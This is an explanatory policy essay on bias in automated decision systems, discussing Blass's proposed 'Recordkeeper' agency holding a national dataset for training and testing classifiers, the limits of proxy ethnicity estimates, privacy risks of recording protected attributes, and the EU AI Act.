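Europeans found the same problem in job ads. The campaign group Global Witness placed ads in France without targeting either sex. Napolitano reports that women made up 93% of the people who saw an ad for preschool teachers and 6% of those who saw one for mechanics. The Dutch human rights institute ruled in February 2025 that Facebook's delivery of job ads was discriminatory, and France's equality regulator agreed that October. Meta rejected the French ruling and said it designs its algorithms to show ads to the people most interested in them. These cases confirm Blass's doubt that removing advertisers' targeting options would be enough.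 They also depended on an outside group that happened to investigate.

### A national dataset that developers cannot see

Blass also considered requiring companies to check systems before release. The Algorithmic Accountability Act, a 2019 bill in Congress that did not become law, would have made large companies and data brokers assess their systems for discrimination and other risks. It would not have covered many small companies with widely used systems, and it would have let companies assess themselves without testing on new data. A regulator would still have had no way to help a company whose only fault was poor data.

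Blass therefore proposed a "Recordkeeper", preferably a new government agency, to hold a large and nationally representative dataset about real people. Volunteers would receive a small payment for their information, including protected attributes. The scheme would work in four steps:

1. The Recordkeeper divides its records into a training set and a separate test set.
2. A developer trains its classifier on the training set without being able to read or copy the records. The Recordkeeper might release encrypted records one at a time, or run the training in an environment it controls.
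3. The Recordkeeper checks that the developer has used suitable bias mitigation, then tests the classifier on the other records.
4. A developer whose classifier fails can retrain it and try again.

With a shared dataset, companies would no longer have to ask their own customers about religion or sexual orientation, and small firms could use data that only very large companies could afford to collect. One well-protected dataset would also be safer than many copies. Fees from developers would cover the running costs.

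Blass is inconsistent about what happens to a classifier that keeps failing. One passage says the Recordkeeper prevents its release, but another says a company may release a biased system if it has taken every appropriate step. The difference matters when the data are insufficient for finding a safe rule, because the second version would then allow the discrimination that led Blass to distrust litigation.

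### Whether a Recordkeeper could work

Existing schemes show that parts of the idea are practical. NIST's face recognition tests, for example, resemble the test half of the proposal because developers cannot see the test photographs. But NIST provides no training data and cannot stop a company from selling a program.

The American health research programme All of Us resembles the training half. It aims to enrol a million volunteers, pays them $25 each for giving samples, and deliberately recruits from groups that medical research has neglected. Unlike Blass's engineers, researchers can look at individual records, but they must analyse them on the programme's own computers and may not download them. Payments to a million volunteers would total $25 million, a small part of the expense of a programme that cost about half a billion dollars a year in its best-funded years.

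The European Health Data Space will create a legal right of access to health records. From March 2029, developers will be able to apply to train and test algorithms on these records in secure environments. They will be able to take away only results that don't identify anyone.

All these schemes concentrate on one kind of data, whereas Blass's would have to serve employers, lenders and advertisers, who want to predict different things. A national dataset might show a woman's education and work history, but not whether she would do well at a particular company. Blass suggested that developers pay the same volunteers for any specialised data they need. That could work for job ads, because the Recordkeeper could show volunteers an ad and record who clicks. For hiring, somebody would have to assess thousands of people for jobs they had not applied for. A company's classifier might also use features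 that the Recordkeeper does not hold, such as activity on the company's own website.

A nationally representative sample is not quite the right aim either. If one adult in 100,000 has a certain combination of traits, a million volunteers will include about ten such people. The Recordkeeper would have to oversample rare groups and record how it did so. Volunteers may also differ from other people. Undocumented immigrants, for example, have good reason not to volunteer, and they may already be missing from companies' records. A national sample can also be a poor match for an employer's applicants, much as one hospital's records sometimes made a classifier worse at another hospital.

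Keeping the data secret would also make it harder for developers to notice mistakes in it. Obermeyer and colleagues could trace a health algorithm's bias to its label because they had the algorithm's data. The Recordkeeper's staff would need to look for such mistakes instead.

Hiding the records does not guarantee privacy either, because a network can memorise some of its training examples and the developer takes the trained network away. Techniques that limit what a network can learn from any one record reduce this risk but make it harder to learn about groups with few members.

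Repeated testing causes a further difficulty. Suppose a discriminatory classifier has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If its developer submits 14 versions and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 51%

The Recordkeeper could use new people for every attempt, but it would soon run out of members of small groups. It could instead make the test stricter after each failure or limit the number of attempts.

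A Recordkeeper for one field, such as medical imaging or consumer credit, looks much more feasible than one for every field. Developers in the same field want similar features and labels, and professional bodies could help decide which combinations to cover. The part used for testing is also easier to build than the part used for training, because testing doesn't require giving developers access to the records.

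### Who records protected attributes

A Recordkeeper would help only with its own volunteers. A company that wants to know how its classifier treats its actual customers still needs their protected attributes, and the law often determines whether it may ask for them. American mortgage lenders already have to ask applicants for their race, ethnicity and sex, although Blass worried that applicants would object to questions about race. Applicants may decline to answer. Federal rules generally forbid the same questions for most other consumer loans.

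Lenders therefore often guess ethnicity from surnames and addresses when they test for discrimination. Guesses like these hide part of the problem. Suppose a lender approves 60% of one group and 40% of another, the groups are equally large, and 80% of its guesses are right in each, regardless of who gets a loan. The people it assigns to the first group then have an approval rate of

0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 40% = 56%

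and those it assigns to the second have a rate of 44%. The true gap is 20 percentage points, but the lender measures 12.

The error is much larger when the group is small. If the second group makes up 5% of applicants, only about 17% of the people the lender assigns to it belong there, because the lender wrongly assigns more people from the large group than it correctly assigns from the small one. The measured gap falls to about three points. Better guesses or a statistical correction would help, but a correction requires knowing how often the guesses are wrong, which again requires data on some people whose ethnicity is known.

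Asking people directly gives better answers but exposes them to other risks. A thief, a hostile employer or a persecuting government could use a list of people's religions or sexual orientations to harm them. Blass would have forbidden the Recordkeeper to share its records with the rest of the government, but a later law can remove such a ban. In 1942 Congress suspended the confidentiality of census records, and the Census Bureau helped the authorities locate the neighbourhoods of Japanese Americans, who were then forcibly removed.

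This danger is a good reason to give the data to an independent body, store names separately from attributes, and collect only what a test requires. It is a weaker reason to collect nothing, because a company that does not know who belongs to a group can discriminate against it for years without noticing. The added danger is usually small for sex and age, which many organisations already record. It is greatest for attributes that people conceal for their own safety, for which a small voluntary test group would be easier to justify than a question on every application form.

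### Whether the system should exist

Some critics object to the whole approach. In *Beyond Debiasing* (2021), a report published by EDRi, Agathe Balayn and Seda Gürses argue that policy centred on biased data turns social and political problems into technical ones and leaves technology companies to solve them. A regulator that checks only the quality of the data may never consider whether the system should be built at all.

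More varied training photographs could equalise a face recognition system's false match rates between ethnic groups, but shoppers might still object to a shop that scans every face. Better data could even make the surveillance more acceptable and so more common. The strict necessity test in Article 4a doesn't address this problem either, because it covers whether sensitive data is necessary to correct a system's bias but not whether the system itself is necessary.

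Blass regarded a ban on neural networks in hiring as overkill, and noted that human decisions might be no less biased. The comparison with humans is a fair argument where someone has to make the decision anyway, as when an employer has more applicants than jobs. It is weaker where the classifier makes a new kind of decision possible, as when a store scans every shopper's face, which nobody would do without the system.

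The AI Act also addresses, outside Article 10, whether a system should be used at all. It bans some uses, including certain kinds of social scoring and most emotion recognition at work. It also requires public bodies and some private deployers to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk system. EDRi welcomed the decision to keep these assessments in the 2026 amendments, but warned that deployers may now refer back to their data protection assessments, which could narrow the inquiry to privacy. Providers and deployers should make this kind of assessment before they collect data on anyone's ethnicity or religion, because if nobody should use the system, there is no reason to hold that data to correct its bias.
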